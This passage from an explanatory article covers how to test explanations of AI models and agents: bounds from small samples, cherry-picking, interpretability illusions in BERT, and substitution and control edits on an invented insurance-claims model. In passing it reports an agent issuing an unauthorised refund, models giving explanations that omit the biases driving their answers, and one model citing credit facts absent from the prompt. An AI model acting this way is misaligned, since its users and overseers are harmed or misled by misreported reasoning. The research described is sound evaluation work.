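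A SHAP chart can also summarise many cases. *TabAgent* (2026) uses one to explain a small classifier that replaces part of an agent. The chart averages scores over tasks held out from training, so it does not rely on a flattering example. The paper concludes that the scores match what experts consider useful. This agreement is evidence of plausibility for the classifier, not for the language model it replaced.

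### What one case can do

One case can prove that something happens. For example, a single agent run that ends in an unauthorised refund proves that the safeguards can fail. One case can also refute a universal claim. Pei and colleagues write that the reinforcement-learning systems in their comparison kept between 7% and 11% in cash whatever the market did, but one of them, A2C, kept 19% to 20%. The rest of their description holds for A2C, because its cash share stayed almost constant.

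A case can also suggest a mechanism or check that a method runs as intended. Pei and colleagues use a single run for this second purpose, to verify that their system adapts to different markets as designed. They report average results over five runs as well, and the comparison shows how misleading one run can be as a guide to performance. These are the Sharpe ratios, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign:

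| Market | The single run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2.60 | 2.55 ± 0.05 |
| Falling | 0.41 | 0.63 ± 0.27 |
| Volatile | 0.83 | 0.45 ± 0.22 |

In volatile markets, the single run did almost twice as well as the average. In falling markets, the system came ninth of 14 methods in the single run but first on average.

### How much a handful of cases can rule out

Suppose a researcher draws n cases at random, and an explanation passes a check in all of them. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

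1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that failure rate, n successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time.

| Random cases, all successful | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

For more than about 20 cases, 3/n is a good approximation. A single failure among 30 cases raises the bound from 10% to about 15%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so five days from the same market crash provide less evidence than five days from different years. The bound also applies only to the population from which the researcher drew the cases. Slany and colleagues tested their agent scores on 100 companies, but they chose the companies with the highest returns in 2016. Their results might not hold for companies that lost money, and those companies may matter more to an auditor.

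Hand-picked cases put no bound on how often an explanation is wrong. Suppose an explanation is wrong for 90% of runs. Five runs chosen at random would all support it only once in 100,000 attempts. But a researcher who looks through 100 runs has a 98% chance of finding at least five that support it, and may choose them because they are the clearest examples.

Readers can't detect this selection from the examples alone. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that someone who sees only the reported explanations cannot reliably tell whether they are typical.

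### Neuron 221

Selecting examples by a fixed rule can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons, the units whose activity makes up a model's internal state. They ran BERT on a large set of sentences and read the ten that activated a neuron most strongly.

The sentences from a question-and-answer website that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings had nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

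They then asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without saying whether the sentences were top-ranked or random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 sets | 2 |
| Top sentences for a random combination of neurons | 27 of 33 sets | 6 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 sets | 11 |

Random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues say this is partly because BERT tends to represent similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences that most strongly activate any neuron or combination are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so they recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

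In the last row, at least one person saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so people who read transcripts may also see patterns that aren't there. A similar problem could arise when a reader judges whether a SHAP chart fits an agent's reasoning. If that reader would also accept 80% of charts from other patients, five matches in a row would occur by chance about a third of the time. The confidence bound is therefore useful only if the check would usually fail when the explanation is wrong.

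A related problem with newer methods is that their results can vary between attempts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives an example in which five automated attempts to describe the same language model feature produced five different descriptions, from "Biographical information" to "Proper nouns". On one metric, their scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. Reporting only the best attempt would give a very different impression from reporting all five.

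The word "illusion" has since acquired a more technical meaning that can be too broad. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions under one such definition, so calling an explanation an illusion doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

### Making a case study stronger evidence

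The simplest remedy is to define the population, draw cases from it at random and publish all of them, including those that don't fit. Researchers can also include a particularly clear example if they label it as hand-picked. Karvonen and colleagues do this for four behaviours and also link to 20 randomly selected investigations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking* recommends announcing the random seeds in advance or following a fixed procedure that combines several seeds. It also recommends that auditors reproduce the reported runs, but notes that this cannot reveal what the researchers left out.

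Researchers should also say beforehand what result would count against the explanation. In the immunotherapy case, they might predict that changing AST to a normal value would lower the agents' risk estimate by at least 0.05. Without a prediction like this, they could interpret almost any change as support.

Making that change is an intervention within the case. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that does this by editing the findings in a patient's case and comparing the predictions before and after. A second edit in *PHO-Agents* could leave the test results alone but replace AST in the list of top measurements with an irrelevant measurement. If the agents then stopped stressing AST, their original emphasis probably came from the list. Each version of the case needs several runs.

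An intervention can rule out rival explanations in one case without showing what happens in others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that complied with a harmful request. Finding a change to the model's internal state that would have made it refuse supports a claim about that prompt, but extending the claim to other prompts requires an account of how the model works. Testing the same change on a random sample of other prompts would at least show how often it works.

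Some researchers want statistical tests to become routine in interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Although the model has learned nothing, some parts of its internal state correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% significance threshold.

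At a 5% significance threshold, a search through 1,000 irrelevant neurons should produce about 50 false discoveries. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop multiple-testing methods for this kind of search. Looking through many transcripts for a good example creates the same problem, but papers rarely report how many the researchers read.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each finding with what the same analysis produces when there is nothing to find. For charts and transcripts, researchers could shuffle the pairs so that each transcript comes with another patient's chart. A reader who doesn't know which pairs are real would then judge how well each transcript fits its chart. If the real pairing fits better than each of 20 random shufflings, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In *PHO-Agents*, however, the real pairs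 should fit better simply because the agents read the top measurements, so this test could not replace the intervention.

Researchers may also keep rerunning a case until the effect looks convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if the results determine when researchers stop testing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals that remain valid when researchers check results as they arrive or direct more tests towards suspected failures. When Asiaee applied them to small image models and GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

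### What close reading finds

Case studies can reveal problems that average scores hide. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) reports similar returns regardless of which language models filled the roles. Those returns did not reveal the most common failure, which was that agents ignored criticism when they revised their proposals. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in heart medicine, describes a team of agents that identified medical problems in 420 clinical notes better than single agents did, but a qualitative analysis of the team's debates found that it was occasionally prone to groupthink.

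Nobody can write a metric for a failure they haven't thought of, so reading individual cases has to come first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a study of one clinical setting, argues that case studies aim for a deeper understanding of a phenomenon and contribute to theory rather than to statistical generalisation.

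This is a good defence of using case studies to discover things, but it doesn't justify calling a system transparent or its explanations reliable, because those claims cover cases the reader hasn't seen. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) describes analysing agents' text as "a practical pathway for understanding LLM-driven decision processes". That seems reasonable if the analysis leads to tests. Such tests matter because some features that had looked helpful proved counterproductive when people used them in the user studies reported in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

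## Checking one explanation from start to finish

In this invented case, an insurer uses a language model to assess household claims from a form with 12 fields. The model refuses a claim. When the insurer runs the same form 30 times, the model refuses it 24 times. A SHAP chart ranks the postcode first. The claimant's adviser concludes that a different postcode would have changed the decision.

A high rank does not establish that a feature caused the prediction. Sarpong and Commey list "Feature i caused the prediction" among the misreadings they have seen in published papers. But the insurer can run the model, so it can test the adviser's claim directly.

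The explanation needs rewording first, because the model samples its answers and would approve the insurance claim about 20% of the time even with the original postcode. The testable version is that another postcode would make a refusal much less likely. The insurer should also decide before the test how large a drop in the refusal rate would matter, say 20 percentage points.

### Deleting the postcode and replacing it

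The insurer tries two edits and runs each edited form 30 times:

| Form | Refusals | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 | | |
| Postcode deleted | 23 of 30 | 3 points | −17 to 24 |
| Another valid postcode | 9 of 30 | 50 points | 28 to 72 |

The intervals come from the usual approximation,

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of refusals before and after the edit, and n is the number of runs of each form. The deletion result settles little, since it is compatible with a drop of 24 points or a rise of 17. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 520 runs of each form. The substitution result is much clearer. Even after widening the interval to allow for two tests, it runs from 25 to 75 points.

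The adviser's claim is about a form with a different postcode, so only the substitution tests it. Deletion shows what the model does with a form that has no postcode, and refusals recorded after deletion could have several causes. The model might treat the gap as a sign of an incomplete claim. The program that counts refusals might include answers that only ask for the missing postcode. Or the other fields might lead to a refusal unless the postcode is unusually favourable, in which case the new postcode helped the claimant more than the old one hurt. Reading the 23 answers may reveal the first two problems, but checking the third requires more postcodes.

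The insurer should also check how the SHAP software removed fields. If it replaced their values with values from other claims, the postcode's high score is consistent with the substitution result. If it deleted them, the score probably comes mostly from coalitions in which other fields were also missing, and those forms look nothing like the real one.

The two edits can also differ in the opposite way. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked models which of two volunteers was incompetent, a rich man checking an oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 almost always answered that they could not tell. Removing the men's wealth from the text led both models to often pick the one asking for help, which revealed their caution about social groups. Swapping who was rich revealed a bias, because it made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely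 to pick the man asking for help. The models' explanations almost never mentioned wealth.

Even the sign of a score can depend on how the source is edited. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for finding facts that a summary omits, gives an example in which replacing "six years" with "four years" in the source produced a score of 0.019, while deleting the duration produced −0.006. In another example, both edits gave the wrong sign, so substitution is not always the more sensitive test.

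### Adding a control edit

Changing the postcode also changes the text, and models sometimes react to edits that should not matter. *perturber* (2026) reports that one type of meaning-preserving edit changed around fifty answers on each model in a set of science questions. Some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and accuracy stayed almost the same.

The insurer can therefore make a control edit, such as changing the claim's reference number. Suppose this gives 25 refusals out of 30. The refusal rate with the new postcode is then 53 percentage points lower than with the control, with an interval of about 32 to 74, so the drop is not a general effect of small edits. If the control had given 12 refusals, most of the apparent effect might have come from making any edit to the form.

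The control should resemble the real edit in size and position. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose between candidates and name a fact missing from the profile of one they rejected. Rastogi then added either a sentence stating such a fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the main test with four options, only the relevant sentence made the model choose that candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant one did in 7. Three other models gave a split of 10 to 6, which could easily be chance.

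Position mattered even for the irrelevant sentence. In 36 cases from a version with six options, it changed the model's choice only when placed in the rejected candidate's profile. In 9 others, it did so only when placed in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. It is also easy to make a control edit the wrong size. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) acknowledges that its control edits were smaller than the human rewrites in one of its datasets. On the insurance form, a code of about the same length on the line next to the postcode would make a good control.

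The substitution should also change only one thing. If the new postcode does not match the town in the address, the model may be reacting to the mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues screened their test items for edits that changed several things at once, and for behaviour that shifted with almost any rewording. Fully investigating one behaviour cost them about $1 to $2 in model calls, so expense is rarely a reason to skip the control.

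### What the insurer still does not know

The insurer has tried one substitute postcode. To learn about postcodes in general, it could draw 60 valid ones at random and run the form once with each. The insurer would learn more from this than from another 60 runs with the same substitute. If the refusal rate stayed near 80%, the claimant's postcode would be ordinary and the first substitute unusually favourable.

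Other claimants may also get different results. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a similar test on 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They kept each applicant's finances the same and changed the neighbourhood figures from those of an area with many minority residents to those of a mostly White area with similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the edited ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference in most places. The prompts left out credit scores and other facts lenders use, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

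The substitution also doesn't show how the model used the postcode. The model might have treated the postcode as a guide to flooding, burglary or the residents' ethnicity, and refusals could fall by 50 points in each case. Asking the model may not help. One of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, a version of Llama specialised for finance, cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompts contained no credit information. The insurer could instead add the property's flood risk to the form and repeat the substitution. If the postcode then made much less difference, flood risk would be a more likely explanation, though not a proven one.

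### Matching the test to the claim

The table below gives the least demanding test that could support each kind of claim. "No change" means that any change is within the limit chosen beforehand, with enough runs to rule out a larger one.

| Claim | Least test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depended on having this field | Delete the field, and compare repeated runs | No change |
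| Another value would have changed the answer | Substitute that value, and make a control edit | No more change than after the control |
| The field had no effect | Delete and replace it, with and without any fields that carry the same information | A change in any version |
| More of it would raise the output | Increase the value in steps | The output falls or stays the same |
| The model relies on it in general | Repeat the substitution on a random sample of cases | No change in most cases |
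| The written reasoning omits an influence | Rerun with and without the influence, with new reasoning each time | No change, or the reasoning mentions it |
| A written step affected the answer | Resample from just before the step | The same mix of answers |
| An agent's action led to the failure | Restore the state before the action, and rerun with a different action | Failure is just as common |
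| The model reasoned in a particular way | Change its internal state where rival accounts predict different results | The predicted change does not occur |

A SHAP chart can help researchers choose which of these tests to run first, but it cannot replace any of them. The test in the last row is the most demanding, because even a successful prediction supports the explanation only over the alternatives that someone thought to test.

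### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes an attribution. The right-hand column shows how the insurer might fill it in, again with invented details:

| Item | Insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output it explains | The claims model; share of answers that refuse |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 12 form fields; signed scores |
| 3. Baseline or reference data | 200 other claims |
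| 4. Value function, or what removal means | Removed fields take values from the other claims |
| 5. Path or choice of coalitions | 100 random orders of the fields |
| 6. Axioms that hold and fail | Scores add up, because the software stores one average per coalition |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Answers per coalition, random seeds and an interval for each score |
| 8. Sanity check | Not done, because the insurer cannot randomise a hosted model's weights |
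| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Effect of replacing the top fields; change in ranking on repetition |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Postcode is correlated with property value |

Sarpong and Commey's example, SHAP scores for a credit-risk model with 14 columns, fits into one paragraph. They offer the list as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The list is good at exposing hidden choices, but no item covers what conclusion readers should draw or whether anyone has tested that conclusion directly. The insurer could therefore complete all ten items without testing the adviser's claim.

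Chaduvula and colleagues propose a looser format that leaves room for such a test, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has three parts:

- The explanation itself. Here it would be the adviser's reworded claim, together with the SHAP chart.
- The evidence and context. The insurer would attach the original form, the three edited versions and all 120 answers.
- Verification signals, which indicate how reliable the explanation is. These would be the refusal counts and intervals for both postcode edits and the control.

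For an agent, the explanation is a trace that links its reasoning to its actions. The evidence includes the user's request, tool calls and results, retrieved documents and changes to the agent's memory. The verification flags broken rules and checks that a replay gives consistent results. The quality of a packet depends on this verification. For ordinary classifiers, Chaduvula and colleagues suggest checking that the ranking is stable, which does not establish that it is faithful. For their agent experiments, they report flags but no replays.

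Neither format covers everything that a sampled or multi-agent system needs. The exact model version and the date are the easiest items to overlook. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts under the same dated identifier in September 2025 and September 2026. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks after the second audit found no detectable change. Facchini could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or only the way it ran the model.

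The report should also give the prompts, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the rule that classifies an answer as "refused" or "approved". Rastogi's first version of such a rule recorded the wrong choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, counting an option the model had just rejected as the one it chose. If this error had not been corrected, it would have produced six significant results instead of four. If a setting is unavailable, the report can say so. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) states that the researchers accessed Claude Opus 5.5 through an undated model name and could not control its sampling settings, so the results describe the model as served on 2 November 2026.

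The number of reruns should be the number of independent runs of the whole system. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates agents making business decisions with or without insurance. It records the exact model snapshot, response limits and retries, but its 262,563 decisions and negotiation rounds come from only six runs. Decisions within a run can influence one another, so the sample size for a claim about the outcome of the whole simulation is closer to six.

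If several agents handle the insurance claim, the removal rule must cover agents and their messages as well as the form. The report should say what replaced a removed agent or message, and whether the other agents ran again after the edit or kept their earlier messages. If one agent had already summarised the form, editing the postcode without rerunning that agent would leave the old postcode in its summary.

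Finally, the report should explain how the insurer chose the claim and the substitute postcode, and how many others it tried. A drop in refusals is much better evidence if the postcode was drawn at random before any runs than if the adviser tried twenty postcodes until refusals fell.
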